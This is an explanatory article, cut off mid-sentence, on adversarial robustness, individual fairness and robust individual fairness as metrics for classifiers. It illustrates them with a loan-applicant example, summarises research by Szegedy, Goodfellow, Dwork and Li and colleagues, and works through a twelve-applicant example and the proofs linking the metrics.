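# Adversarial robustness, individual fairness and robust individual fairness as evaluation metrics for classifiers

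## What are the three metrics, and why were they proposed?

Adversarial robustness, individual fairness and robust individual fairness are metrics for evaluating classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into fixed categories such as "approve" and "refuse". An evaluator computes each metric by altering inputs slightly and checking which category the classifier then assigns. Adversarial robustness (AR) means that the decision on an input stays correct under every small change the evaluator allows. Individual fairness (IF) means that similar individuals receive similar decisions. In tests, two people usually count as similar if they differ only in an attribute such as race, gender or age. Robust individual fairness (RIF) means that a person and everyone who differs from that person only in such an attribute all receive the correct decision, under every allowed change.

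Individual fairness came from theoretical computer science in 2012, and adversarial robustness from image recognition in 2013. Robust individual fairness comes from a single group of researchers around Xuran Li and Peng Wu, who started the work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing and published it between 2022 and 2026.

### One loan applicant

Suppose a bank runs loan applications through a classifier. One applicant, Ana, is 34, has worked for the same employer for six years, earns 41,000 a year and wants to borrow 15,000. Each of these entries is a feature, and the classifier turns the features into a label, "approve" or "refuse". Most classifiers first compute a probability (say, 0.57 that Ana will repay) and then compare it with a threshold. The label without the probability is called the hard label.

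The bank trains the classifier on past applications whose outcomes it knows. An application's ground-truth label is the correct answer; for example, Ana's is "approve" because she would repay. The bank keeps some past applications out of training as a test set. Test accuracy is the share of test applications that the classifier labels correctly.

Suppose the classifier gets 95 of 100 test applications right, including Ana's. Ana could have rounded her income to 40,900, or written "office clerk" instead of "clerk", and no sensible loan officer would consider her a worse risk. Such a change is called a perturbation, and it is admissible if the evaluator allows it on the assumption that the correct answer stays the same. The test set has no copy of Ana's file with either change, so the classifier's 95% accuracy doesn't show whether it would still approve her.

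It also doesn't measure how the classifier would treat someone identical to Ana except for gender. Gender is a sensitive attribute here, meaning a feature that should not affect the decision. A copy of Ana's file in which only sensitive attributes differ is her counterpart. If the evaluator lists two genders and five races, Ana has ten counterparts, including herself. The test set will contain men, but rarely one with exactly Ana's job, income and loan.

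The evaluator chooses which features count as sensitive, and these can include features that discrimination law doesn't protect. In *Accurate Fairness*, Li, Wu and Su (2022) used data from the travel company Ctrip to test whether customers who paid the same price for the same room got the same service recommendations regardless of their consumption habits. Consumption habits were the sensitive feature in that test, as gender is in Ana's example.

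### Small changes, wrong answers

Before 2013, most researchers assumed that a network which generalises well to new images also behaves sensibly on slightly altered versions of them. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues with first observing otherwise, in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They also coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has deliberately made a small change to so that the model gets it wrong.

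Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a classifier assign a chosen wrong label. One of their networks read handwritten digits and mislabelled only 1.64% of the test images. With pixel values running from 0 to 1, changes averaging 0.058 in size were enough to reduce its accuracy on the training images to 0%. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on that network, and noise of size 0.3 caused a 5% error rate. Misclassified images therefore lie all around an ordinary image, but random sampling rarely finds them. This is why a test of adversarial robustness uses an attack to search for them and not just random noise.

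The failures were also not limited to one trained network. Images altered to fool one network also fooled a smaller one in 20.3% of cases, although images altered to fool the smaller network fooled the larger one in only 6.6%.

A year later, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offered a simple explanation. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. If every feature shifts by a small amount ε in the direction that increases the sum, the sum rises by ε·m·n, where n is the number of features and m is the average absolute value of the weights. For a digit image with 784 pixels, a shift of 0.01 per pixel moves the sum by 7.84m, so many changes that are each too small to notice can add up to a large one. Goodfellow et al. argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen. They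 tested a linear model that told 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, which rose to 99% on images altered with ε = 0.25. That shift is a quarter of the pixel range, which is not tiny, but they note that people can still read the digits easily.

Ana's application has perhaps a dozen features, so small shifts can add up much less than they do across an image's 784 pixels. Experiments are therefore needed to find out whether loan classifiers share the weakness of image classifiers.

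### Similar people, similar decisions

Cynthia Dwork, Moritz Hardt and colleagues proposed individual fairness in 2012 under the name "fairness through awareness". As Li and colleagues summarize it in *Accurate Fairness*, the distance between two people sets an upper limit on the distance between their outcomes. If Ana and another applicant are nearly alike in everything that matters for a loan, their chances of approval must be nearly alike too. But somebody has to define the distance between people, and the definition will be different for loans than for, say, parole.

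In 2017, Sainyam Galhotra, Yuriy Brun and Alexandra Meliou used a narrower version, called causal discrimination, that avoids this difficulty. Under their definition, two people are similar only if they differ solely in sensitive attributes, and they are treated similarly only if they receive identical decisions. Ana is compared only with counterparts who match her in every other attribute. This is convenient for testing classifiers because a program can generate thousands of counterparts. Robust individual fairness takes its definition of similarity from causal discrimination.

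Lawyers had noticed the underlying problem as well. In *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference*, Bambauer, Mayer and Zarsky (2022) wrote that an aversion to treating two people very differently over a slight difference in their attributes had already begun to affect regulatory practice in employment and lending, although nobody had yet defined what was wrong. Their description fits Ana and her male copy, but also Ana and a neighbour who earns 100 less. In computer science, *Monitoring robustness and individual fairness* (Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues, 2025) groups robustness and individual fairness under "input-output robustness", meaning that slight changes in the input should not cause large changes in the output.

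However, a test of adversarial robustness compares a decision with the correct answer, while a test of individual fairness compares two decisions with each other, whether or not they are correct. A classifier that refused every applicant would therefore get a perfect fairness score. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) use this extreme case in *The Double-Edged Sword of Input Perturbations to Robust Accurate Fairness* to show why fairness tests alone are not enough.

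### From accurate fairness to robust individual fairness

The line of papers that led to the joint metric began with *Accurate Fairness*, in which Li and colleagues describe a bank deciding who should get loans. Accurate predictions reduce the bank's risk, but past lending may have favoured privileged applicants, and a classifier that fits the record closely will reproduce that preference or even exaggerate it. Giving everyone the same access to loans would be fair in a trivial sense, but the bank would lend to people who cannot repay. Li and colleagues therefore proposed accurate fairness, which requires a classifier to predict an individual's own ground-truth label for both that individual and all counterparts. If Ana's correct label is "approve", she and her male copy must both get "approve". The definition leaves out people who are merely similar to Ana because they may have different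 correct answers, and a classifier trained to treat them all alike would learn to be wrong about some of them.

Accurate fairness removes the gap between Ana and her male copy, but it does not correct the skewed record. If the bank's data wrongly mark Ana as a bad risk, a classifier that refuses her and all her counterparts satisfies the criterion perfectly.

Accurate fairness did not involve perturbations. *RobustFair* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) added them, on the grounds that each existing test misses some failures. Suppose that a small edit to the file leaves Ana approved but gets her male copy refused. The classifier passes a robustness test on Ana's file, because her own decision is still correct. Later papers call this outcome robust biased. If the edit instead gets both of them refused, the classifier passes a fairness test, because the two decisions agree. This outcome is called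 unrobust fair. An evaluator who runs only one of the tests will miss one of these failures. This remains the best argument for a joint score and needs no experiment to support it, but it does not establish how often the two outcomes occur in real classifiers.

RobustFair estimated the correct label of each altered input using the loss function (the measure of error that guides training) of the classifier under test, so the classifier influenced the labels it was judged against. Its successors dropped this method. In *The Double-Edged Sword*, Li and colleagues defined "robust accurate fairness" against the label of the original input, which the perturbation is assumed not to change. They ran their attack on four datasets of personal records, covering income, credit, bank marketing and the risk of reoffending. On average, only 22.4% of the attacked instances still had decisions that were both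 accurate and fair.

That preprint dates from April 2024. Li, Ma and colleagues (2024) renamed the criterion robust individual fairness in a reworked version, *Perturbation Effects on Accuracy and Fairness among Similar Individuals*, and presented the final form at KDD, a data-mining conference, in August 2026. By then they had moved from tables of numbers to text, where a counterpart is, for example, an economist's biography with "he" replaced by "she".

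In one of their examples of a failure, a classifier had to predict from a short description, written in sentences, whether a 28-year-old Black woman who worked in protective services earned more than $50,000 a year. It correctly answered no for her and for a counterpart whose race was American Indian. The attack then changed "9th" to "Grade 9", "Female" to "Lady" and "United-States" to "USA", and reworded her age. The classifier now predicted that she earned more than $50,000, and its answers for the two women no longer matched.

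### How an attack becomes a score

No evaluator can try every allowed change to every file, so each of the three scores relies on an attack, which is a search for a change that makes the classifier fail. The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the search finds a failure, and the resistance rate is one minus that. If an attack finds failures on 300 of 1,000 applications, the attack success rate is 0.30 and the resistance rate is 0.70. A failure is a wrong decision for Ana under AR, a disagreement between Ana and a counterpart under IF, and a wrong decision for any member of the set under RIF.

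Readers have to check whether a table reports resistance rates, where higher is better, or attack success rates, where lower is better. In the KDD paper, Li and colleagues report a RIF resistance rate of 0.605 for the language model DeBERTa-v3. An earlier draft listed attack success rates, and the most robust of its seven models had the lowest rate, 0.2662.

A failure found by an attack is real if the change to the input really was harmless. Finding no failure is much weaker evidence that the input is safe, because a better search might have succeeded. The resistance rate is therefore an upper limit on the share of inputs that are truly safe, and a weak attack can make any classifier look more robust than it is. Restricting the search can have the same effect. In the KDD experiments, every attack could alter only the 20 most important words of an input, and a higher limit might have uncovered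 more failures.

Attacks also differ in how much access to the model they need. With white-box access, the attacker has the whole model, as the bank's own engineers do, and can calculate how its output responds to a change in each feature. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and read the outputs, as a consumer group might do through the bank's website. RobustFair needed white-box access, while the KDD version needs only queries. To compare the KDD version with an older fairness attack that relied on white-box calculations, Li and colleagues had to rebuild the older attack to work by queries, so the older attack's fairness scores depend partly on their adaptation.

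### Two confusions of name

Much public discussion of algorithmic fairness concerns group fairness, which compares averages between groups. Statistical parity, the simplest version, requires equal approval rates. The bank achieves parity if it approves 60 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, but Ana may still be one of the 40 women refused when her male copy would have got the loan, as long as the classifier favours women in other cases. Conversely, a classifier that ignores gender treats every applicant the same as their counterpart of the other gender, but it will approve fewer women if the women in the data earn less.

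The two kinds of fairness also call for different evidence. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that any failure of individual fairness should produce finite evidence of it. Two decisions are enough in Ana's case, her refusal and her copy's approval. Li and colleagues prove a limited link between the two kinds of fairness. When a classifier gives each person and all of that person's counterparts the correct label, it satisfies statistical parity, but only over an artificial population in which each person appears with all of their counterparts and shares one label with them. The bank's real customers are not such a population.

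The phrase "robust fairness" can also mislead, because in much of the machine-learning literature it means equal adversarial robustness across classes, the categories the classifier assigns. An image classifier that withstands attacks on pictures of cars but not on pictures of cats lacks robust fairness in this sense. In the bank example, the comparison would be between applicants who deserve approval and applicants who deserve refusal, regardless of gender.

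Some papers compare social groups under attack. Vedant Nanda and colleagues (2021) used the term "robustness bias" for cases where some groups of people are easier to attack than others. *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy* (Chai, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a model that seems fair can show large gaps between groups after imperceptible changes to its inputs. Both compare group averages. If an attack overturns correct decisions for 30 of 100 women and 30 of 100 men, it reveals no robustness bias, but all 60 people count as failures of robust individual fairness.

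## What does each metric require of a classifier?

All three requirements can be written in the same notation. Let v be Ana's file, which lists her ordinary features (job, income, size of loan) followed by her sensitive attributes. Her correct label is y, and f(v) is the classifier's output for her. A perturbation δ is a change to the file, v + δ is the changed file, and Δ is the set of all changes the evaluator allows.

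I(v) is the set of Ana's counterparts, including Ana herself. Its size is the product of the number of possible values for each sensitive attribute, so two genders and five races gave Ana ten counterparts. In *Accurate Fairness*, Li and colleagues also treated age, which had 71 possible values, as sensitive in a set of census records, so each person there has up to 710 counterparts.

The definitions also need two distances. D measures how far apart two outputs are, such as "approve" and "refuse", or 0.57 and 0.80, and d measures how far apart two people are. The choice of D is rarely controversial, but the choice of d can determine whether a classifier passes or fails.

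### Adversarial robustness

A classifier is adversarially robust on Ana's file if

D(y, f(v + δ)) < τ for every δ in Δ,

where τ is a tolerance that the evaluator chooses. The y in this formula is the correct label of the original file. Under label invariance, the same y also serves for every changed file.

The tolerance matters if f outputs probabilities. Suppose f gives Ana a 0.57 probability of repaying, y is 1, and D is the difference between the two, so D is 0.43. If the bank approves everyone above 0.5, then a tolerance of 0.5 tests whether Ana keeps her approval. A tolerance of 0.3 is stricter than the bank's rule, and Ana would fail the test even with her file unchanged.

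With hard labels, D is 0 if the label is right and 1 if it is wrong, so every τ between 0 and 1 gives the same test. Robustness then means y = f(v + δ) for every allowed change δ. In the earlier draft of the KDD paper, Li and colleagues use the version with a tolerance when they compare the metrics, but the exact equation in a theorem. The two versions are equivalent for hard labels but not for probabilities.

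### Individual fairness between any two people

The formal version of individual fairness comes from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, the preprint of their 2012 conference paper. Their classifier, M, is randomised. It gives each person a probability for every possible outcome, and the bank then draws the outcome by lot. Ana might have a 0.7 chance of approval and a 0.3 chance of refusal. The condition is

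D(M(u), M(w)) ≤ d(u, w) for every two people u and w.

This is a Lipschitz condition, which means that the output can't change by more than the input does. Dwork and colleagues first consider the statistical distance for D, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities of each outcome. When the only outcomes are approval and refusal, it equals the difference between the two chances of approval. An applicant at distance 0.1 from Ana must therefore have a chance of approval between 0.6 and 0.8.

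Someone has to define d. In a hiring example, *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020) includes in d the difference in two candidates' years of experience, divided by the largest such difference in the data. If the largest difference is 20 years, candidates with six and eight years of experience are 0.1 apart on that feature. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator or a civil rights organisation to supply d, and wanted it to be public.

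The statistical distance can be small even when two people's chances of a rare outcome differ by a large factor. If one person has a 1% chance of seeing an advertisement for a good credit card and another has a 5% chance, the statistical distance is only 0.04, although the second person is five times as likely to see it. Dwork and colleagues also give a distance based on ratios, under which the probabilities of any outcome for u and w can differ by a factor of at most e^d. For d = 0.1 the factor is about 1.11, so if one person has a 1% chance, the other can have at most about a 1.11% chance.

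Later papers usually write the bound as K·d, where the constant K sets how strict the condition is. *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) and *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) both use this form. The second paper also notes that several works enforce the condition only among near neighbours to make it practical on large datasets.

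The classifier that refuses everyone satisfies the individual fairness condition under any d, but this does little harm in the framework of Dwork and colleagues. They treat fairness as a constraint in an optimisation problem, where the bank picks the classifier with the smallest expected loss among all those that satisfy the condition. Accuracy is therefore part of the framework but not of the definition of fairness, so an evaluator who checks only the fairness condition of a finished classifier ignores accuracy. Robust individual fairness restores accuracy by including the correct label in the condition itself.

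### The trouble with hard labels

Dwork and colleagues made their classifier random because a fixed cutoff can treat nearly identical people differently. If the bank approves everyone whose computed probability of repayment is 0.5 or above, an applicant at 0.501 gets the loan and one at 0.499 doesn't.

Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, showed that no clever choice of threshold avoids this. They work with a looser condition,

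|f(u) − f(w)| ≤ α·d(u, w) + β,

in which β is a fixed amount by which the outputs may differ even if u and w are nearly identical. Consider a single hard-label classifier that approves some people and refuses others, on features that can vary continuously, such as income. Wu and colleagues prove that no β below 1 is enough, however large α is. Somewhere the classifier switches from "refuse" to "approve", and two applicants can sit on either side of that point as close together as one likes. Their distance shrinks towards zero while their decisions still differ by 1. Since hard labels never differ by more than 1, a β of 1 would permit anything.

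A random threshold solves the problem on average. The bank draws one number r between 0 and 1 and approves everyone whose probability is at least r. Two applicants with probabilities 0.57 and 0.55 get different answers only if r falls between them, which has a chance of 0.02. Wu and colleagues prove that this procedure exactly preserves the fairness of the original probabilities, averaged over possible draws. But once the bank has drawn r, it has an ordinary hard-label classifier, which gives different answers to the applicants just above and just below r.

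The bank could instead hold a separate lottery for each application. Wu and colleagues warn that the same person could then apply twice and get different answers, and that a classifier that is 99% accurate on each input will probably make a mistake within a few hundred attempts, which helps anyone who can keep trying. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) finds a similar conflict where applicants can use resources to change their features and get a better decision. Under certain conditions, no fixed threshold can be individually fair in that setting, but a randomised one can.

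A bank that issues hard labels can satisfy Dwork's condition over all pairs of applicants only by approving everyone or refusing everyone. This problem does not arise if the evaluator compares people only with their counterparts. Ana and her male copy, for example, are always one whole step apart, and a classifier can give them the same label.

### Individual fairness as the tests define it

The definition that the attacks use combines this restriction to counterparts with perturbations. A classifier is individually fair on v if

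D(f(v + δ), f(v′ + δ)) ≤ K·d(v + δ, v′ + δ) for every counterpart v′ in I(v) and every δ in Δ.

This requirement does not use the correct label y. Ana and her counterparts differ only in gender or race, so what it requires of their predictions depends on the distance d assigns to those differences.

If d ignores sensitive attributes, every counterpart is at distance zero from Ana, so K·d is zero for any K and the outputs must be identical. Strictly, a mathematical distance can't be zero between two different items, but Dwork and colleagues drop that requirement in a footnote. The causal discrimination test of Galhotra and colleagues is therefore a special case of Dwork's condition in which d is zero between counterparts, and *Machine learning fairness notions* describes it that way.

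Alternatively, d may count sensitive attributes like any other feature. If gender adds 1 to the distance and K is 0.2, the classifier can give Ana and her male copy chances of approval that differ by 0.2 and still pass the test. The bound can also depend on arbitrary coding. If a dataset stores five races as the numbers 1 to 5, races 1 and 5 are four times as far apart as races 1 and 2, so the definition permits four times as much difference in treatment.

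With hard labels, the difference between two labels is either 0 or 1, so the labels must agree if K·d is below 1, and any pair passes if K·d is 1 or more. If K = 0.2 and age is measured in years, Ana, who is 34, must get the same label as a copy of her aged 38, but not necessarily as a copy aged 39 or older. To detect discrimination with hard labels, an evaluator has to keep K·d below 1 for every counterpart, most simply by setting d to zero between counterparts.

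The formula applies the same δ to both files. This is shared perturbation, which the earlier draft of the KDD paper uses throughout. The evaluator can also perturb the files separately, for instance by rounding Ana's income to 40,900 while leaving her male copy's at 41,000. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related relaxation, in which two people still count as similar if each ordinary attribute j differs by at most a small amount ε_j. Separate perturbation is the harder test because it includes every shared change and adds many more pairs to check.

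All of these conditions concern one person and that person's counterparts. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) distinguishes individual fairness for a sample from individual fairness for a whole domain, meaning every possible input in some range. The papers by Li and colleagues measure the first kind for each input in a test set and average the results, so a perfect score on 1,000 test files doesn't establish how the classifier treats untested files.

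### Three versions of robust individual fairness

In symbols, accurate fairness, the predecessor without perturbations, requires

D(y, f(v′)) ≤ K·d(v, v′) for every v′ in I(v).

Li and colleagues call the stricter version, in which every output must equal y, accurate parity. The two versions are the same if d ignores sensitive attributes, because the permitted error is then zero.

The earlier draft of the KDD paper added the perturbation. There, Li and colleagues require

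D(y, f(v′)) ≤ K·d(v + δ, v′) for every δ in Δ and every v′ in I(v + δ).

I(v + δ) is the set of counterparts of the changed file, so a change to Ana's income also appears in her male copy's file. The set also contains Ana's changed file. That file's distance from itself is zero, so the permitted error on it is zero, whatever K is. Li and colleagues use this step to prove that the condition includes both adversarial robustness and individual fairness.

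It also makes the condition lopsided if d counts sensitive attributes. Suppose gender adds 1 to the distance, K is 0.2, and the classifier gives Ana a probability of exactly 1.0 and her male copy 0.8 under every allowed change. If Ana's file is in the test set, the classifier satisfies the definition, because the copy's error of 0.2 is within the bound. If the copy's file is in the test set, the same classifier fails, because his error must then be zero. Classifiers that output probabilities almost never output exactly 1.0, so the condition is realistic only for hard labels.

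The draft also has a rule for choosing K from data. The evaluator takes pairs of changed files and counterparts from a validation set (records kept apart for making choices of this kind) and computes for each pair

r = D(y, f(v′)) / d(v + δ, v′),

which is the counterpart's error per unit of distance. K is the 95th percentile of the finite values of r, the value that 95% of them do not exceed. There is also an absolute tolerance τ, and the permitted error is the smaller of K·d and τ.

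The weakness of this rule is that r includes the errors of the classifier under test. If one classifier's errors are five times as large as another's, its K will also be five times as large, and about 95% of the pairs will satisfy the K·d bound in both cases. The effect is more abrupt with hard labels. Suppose that d is 1 between any two different counterparts. If a classifier mislabels 4% of the counterparts in the sample, the 95th percentile of r is 0, and every mislabelled counterpart is a violation. If it mislabels 6%, K is 1, and the bound permits all of its errors on counterparts. The evaluator can prevent this only by setting τ below 1.

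If d ignores sensitive attributes, the rule cannot produce a K, because every r has a zero denominator and no finite values remain. The attack success rates in the draft count inaccurate and unfair decisions directly, so the rule may not have distorted them. But an evaluator who applied the written criterion could get a better result for a worse classifier.

In the KDD version, Li and colleagues replaced K·d with one fixed tolerance ε:

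D(y, f(v′ + δ)) ≤ ε for every v′ in I(v) and every δ in Δ.

The formula in the main text of the KDD paper has v where the appendix has y. The intended symbol must be y, since D compares two outputs and v is an input.

This version has no d, so it avoids the problems with coding and with K. It treats Ana and her copy alike, and a classifier with larger errors does not get a looser bound. With hard labels and ε below 1, it requires the correct label for everyone in I(v) under every allowed change. Adversarial robustness requires the same for Ana alone. Shared and separate perturbations give the same result, provided every counterpart may undergo the same changes, because the classifier has to be right on each changed file separately and the list of changed files is the same either way.

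The fixed tolerance still assumes label invariance in two ways: the same label y must be correct for every changed file and for every counterpart. If either assumption is false, a classifier can fail the test by giving the right answer.

### Four outcomes for an individual and the counterparts

For each change to Ana's file, the evaluator can check whether the classifier still classifies Ana correctly and whether it gives her counterparts the same decision it gives her. This produces four possible outcomes, each of which the KDD version labels robust or unrobust, and fair or biased. The older names, in brackets, come from *Accurate Fairness*, which used them for decisions on unchanged files.

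| | Counterparts get the same decision | At least one counterpart gets a different decision |
|---|---|---|
| **The individual's decision is correct** | robust fair (true fair) | robust biased (true biased) |
| **The individual's decision is wrong** | unrobust fair (false fair) | unrobust biased (false biased) |

When a person has many counterparts, a different decision for just one of them is enough to make the outcome robust biased. This happens, for example, if the classifier correctly approves Ana and eight of her nine counterparts but refuses the ninth.

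Whether an outcome is called robust biased or unrobust biased depends on which member of the pair is in the test set. Suppose the correct label is "approve" and the classifier approves Ana but refuses her male copy. The outcome is robust biased if Ana is in the test set and unrobust biased if her copy is. With only two possible labels, one member of a disagreeing pair always gets the correct label, but with three or more, both can get different wrong labels.

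In *Accurate Fairness*, Li and colleagues trained a three-layer network on the Ctrip hotel data. On unchanged files, 41.2% of its predictions were true fair, 25.1% true biased, 11.2% false fair and 22.5% false biased. The network's accuracy is the sum of the two "true" shares, about 66%. Its individual fairness is the sum of the two "fair" shares, about 52%, but only 41.2% of its predictions were both correct and fair.

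Li and colleagues also turned the shares into ratios. Fair precision is the fraction of accurate predictions that are also fair, here 0.412 out of 0.663, or 0.62. Fair recall is the fraction of fair predictions that are also accurate, and it averaged 0.79. Lower values mean more bias among the correct decisions and more error among the consistent ones, respectively.

On an unchanged file, each person has exactly one outcome. A test under perturbation covers many changes to the file, and one change may produce a robust biased outcome for Ana while another produces an unrobust fair one. The shares of people whom an attack can push into each kind of failure can therefore add up to more than 1, as Li and colleagues note about their own results. Ana passes the robustness test if no change leads to either unrobust outcome, and the fairness test if no change leads to either biased outcome. She passes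 the joint test only if every change gives her a robust fair outcome.

### Twelve applicants and three classifiers

A small invented example shows how to calculate scores from the definitions. A bank knows each applicant's credit score x and group a, a sensitive attribute that is either 0 or 1. Each group has six applicants, with x equal to −1, −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. The correct decision is "accept" if x is at least 0 and "reject" otherwise, regardless of group. Each applicant therefore has exactly one counterpart besides themselves, the applicant with the same x in the other group.

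The evaluator may raise or lower x by up to 0.2, and must make the same change to both members of a pair. The classifier outputs hard labels and d ignores the group, so the two decisions must be identical.

Classifier A accepts applicants if x is at least 0, which is the correct rule. Classifier B accepts applicants in group 0 if x is at least 0.25 and applicants in group 1 if x is at least −0.25. Classifier C rejects everyone.

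The table shows which applicants each classifier gets right under every allowed change. For the other applicants, it gives one value of x at which the classifier's decision is wrong.

| Original x | Correct decision | Range after changes | A, both groups | B, group 0 | B, group 1 | C, both groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | reject | −1.2 to −0.8 | correct | correct | correct | correct |
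| −0.3 | reject | −0.5 to −0.1 | correct | correct | wrong at −0.1 | correct |
| −0.1 | reject | −0.3 to 0.1 | wrong at 0.1 | correct | wrong at −0.1 | correct |
| 0.1 | accept | −0.1 to 0.3 | wrong at −0.1 | wrong at 0.1 | correct | wrong at 0.1 |
| 0.3 | accept | 0.1 to 0.5 | correct | wrong at 0.1 | correct | wrong at 0.3 |
| 1 | accept | 0.8 to 1.2 | correct | correct | correct | wrong at 1 |

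Adversarial robustness is the fraction of applicants whom the classifier always gets right. A and B each succeed on four of the six applicants in each group, so both score eight of twelve, or 0.67. C is right about the three applicants in each group who deserve rejection, so it scores six of twelve, or 0.50.

A loses points although it follows the correct rule exactly, because no classifier that sees only x and the group can meet all the test's requirements. The applicant at −0.1 must still be rejected after a change that raises x to 0.1, but the applicant who started at 0.1 must be accepted there. The same conflict arises between the applicants at −0.3 and 0.1, who can both be moved to −0.1, and between those at −0.1 and 0.3, who can both be moved to 0.1. These last two pairs have no applicant in common, so every classifier fails on at least two of these four applicants in each group. The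 highest possible robustness score on this test is therefore 0.67, which both A and B reach.

For individual fairness, the evaluator counts the applicants whose decision always matches their counterpart's. A doesn't use the group, so the decisions always match and it scores 12 out of 12, or 1. C also scores 1, because it gives everyone the same decision. B gives the two groups different decisions whenever x is at least −0.25 and below 0.25. After an allowed change, x can be in that interval if it started at −0.3, −0.1, 0.1 or 0.3, but not if it started at −1 or 1. Only the four applicants at −1 and 1 pass, so B scores 4 out of 12, or 0.33.

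Robust individual fairness requires the classifier to always be right about both the applicant and the counterpart. A's mistakes fall on the same values of x in both groups, so its score stays at 8 out of 12, or 0.67. C's score stays at 0.50 for the same reason. B can be wrong at 0.1 and 0.3 in group 0 and at −0.3 and −0.1 in group 1, so at each of these four values it can misclassify one member of the pair. Only the four applicants at −1 and 1 meet the requirement, so B scores 0.33.

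The next table sorts the twelve applicants by the worst outcome that any allowed change produces. No applicant in this example can have two different kinds of failure, so each row adds up to twelve.

| Classifier | Robust fair | Robust biased | Unrobust fair | Unrobust biased | AR | IF | RIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
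| C | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |

A and B have the same adversarial robustness score, although B holds group 0 to a stricter standard than group 1. A and C have the same individual fairness score, although C rejects every deserving applicant. The joint score is different for all three classifiers, but it doesn't show why. A's four failures all occur when both members of a pair get the same wrong answer, while B's eight failures are all disagreements between the groups.

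The scores also depend on choices in the definitions that a published score may not mention. If the evaluator switches to perturbing the members of each pair separately, A's fairness score drops from 1 to 0.67. In the pair at 0.1, one applicant can stay there and be accepted while the other moves to −0.1 and is rejected. The pair at −0.1 can also receive different decisions. B and C keep their fairness scores, and all three classifiers keep their robust individual fairness scores.

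The treatment of the group attribute has a larger effect. If d counts the group, so that counterparts are at distance 1, and K is 1, then counterparts' labels may differ by 1. B's individual fairness score therefore rises from 0.33 to 1, although B still has a different threshold for each group. Under the draft's definition of robust individual fairness, B must still classify the applicant correctly but may misclassify the counterpart, so its joint score rises from 0.33 to 0.67, the same as A's.

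The 95th-percentile rule would give this K without anyone choosing it, because even on unchanged files B is wrong about two of the twelve counterparts (17%), well above the 5% at which K jumps from 0 to 1. B's joint score returns to 0.33 if the evaluator sets τ below 1 or uses the fixed tolerance of the KDD version with ε below 1.

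## Does passing one metric guarantee passing another?

If a classifier passes robust individual fairness for an applicant, it also passes adversarial robustness for that applicant. Robust individual fairness also guarantees individual fairness, but the guarantee is exact only for hard labels and approximate for probabilities. Neither adversarial robustness nor individual fairness guarantees the other. Here, "passing" means that the condition holds for every allowed change, not merely that an attack found no violation.

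### The theorem in both directions

In the KDD version, Li and colleagues prove that RIF leads to the other two metrics and that the other two lead back to a weaker form of RIF. They start from a classifier that satisfies robust individual fairness on Ana's file v with tolerance ε:

D(y, f(v′ + δ)) ≤ ε for every v′ in I(v) and every δ in Δ.

Ana belongs to her own set of counterparts, so v′ can be v. The condition then becomes D(y, f(v + δ)) ≤ ε, which is adversarial robustness with the same tolerance.

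Individual fairness compares two outputs with each other, so this step needs the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. With the correct label y as the third point,

D(f(v + δ), f(v′ + δ)) ≤ D(f(v + δ), y) + D(y, f(v′ + δ)) ≤ ε + ε = 2ε.

If the outputs for Ana and her male copy are each within 0.1 of the correct answer, they are at most 0.2 apart.

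The factor of 2 matters when the correct answer can lie between the two outputs. A model that predicts incomes could place Ana 2,000 too low and her copy 2,000 too high, leaving them 4,000 apart. In classification, the correct probability is 0 or 1, so the two outputs can't lie on opposite sides of it. If Ana and her copy both deserve approval and both have approval probabilities of at least 0.9, the gap between them can't exceed 0.1. For classifiers, the gap is therefore at most ε, including with three or more classes if D is the statistical distance.

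Even a gap of ε is too large for the strictest version of individual fairness, in which d ignores sensitive attributes and the outputs must be identical. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the classifier gives Ana a probability of 0.90 and her copy 0.85. RIF holds because both are within the tolerance, but IF fails because the outputs differ. Li and colleagues describe 2ε as a Lipschitz bound, but a Lipschitz bound shrinks as two people become more alike, while 2ε stays the same. The bound in the earlier draft was K·d, because its definition forced Ana's error to be zero, which removed one of the two terms.

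For the opposite direction, Li and colleagues assume AR with tolerance ε and IF with the bound K·d. This time Ana's output is the intermediate point:

D(y, f(v′ + δ)) ≤ D(y, f(v + δ)) + D(f(v + δ), f(v′ + δ)) ≤ ε + K·d(v + δ, v′ + δ).

If d ignores sensitive attributes, the last term is zero and the same error tolerance applies to Ana and every counterpart, as RIF requires. If d includes them, the guarantee is weaker and may rule nothing out. For example, if ε = 0.3 and K = 0.2 per year of age, a counterpart four years older than Ana may have an error of up to 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1. An error on a probability can't exceed 1, so this bound has no effect.

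The two directions therefore do not form an equivalence when the classifier outputs probabilities. A classifier with RIF at tolerance 0.1 has AR at 0.1 and, by the theorem, IF at 0.2. Applying the opposite direction to those two tolerances guarantees RIF only at 0.3.

### Cross-entropy does not fit the proof

The proof holds for any D that is symmetric and satisfies the triangle inequality. Li and colleagues give cross-entropy as their example of D, but it has neither property. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function for training classifiers, is −Σ pᵢ ln qᵢ for two outputs p and q, summed over the classes i. If p is the correct label, this reduces to −ln of the probability that q gives to the correct class, so a probability of 0.9 gives an error of 0.105.

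Suppose that Ana and her male copy both deserve approval, and that the classifier gives each of them exactly 0.9 for "approve" and 0.1 for "refuse". Each has an error of 0.105, so by the theorem their outputs should be at most 0.211 apart. But the cross-entropy between the outputs is

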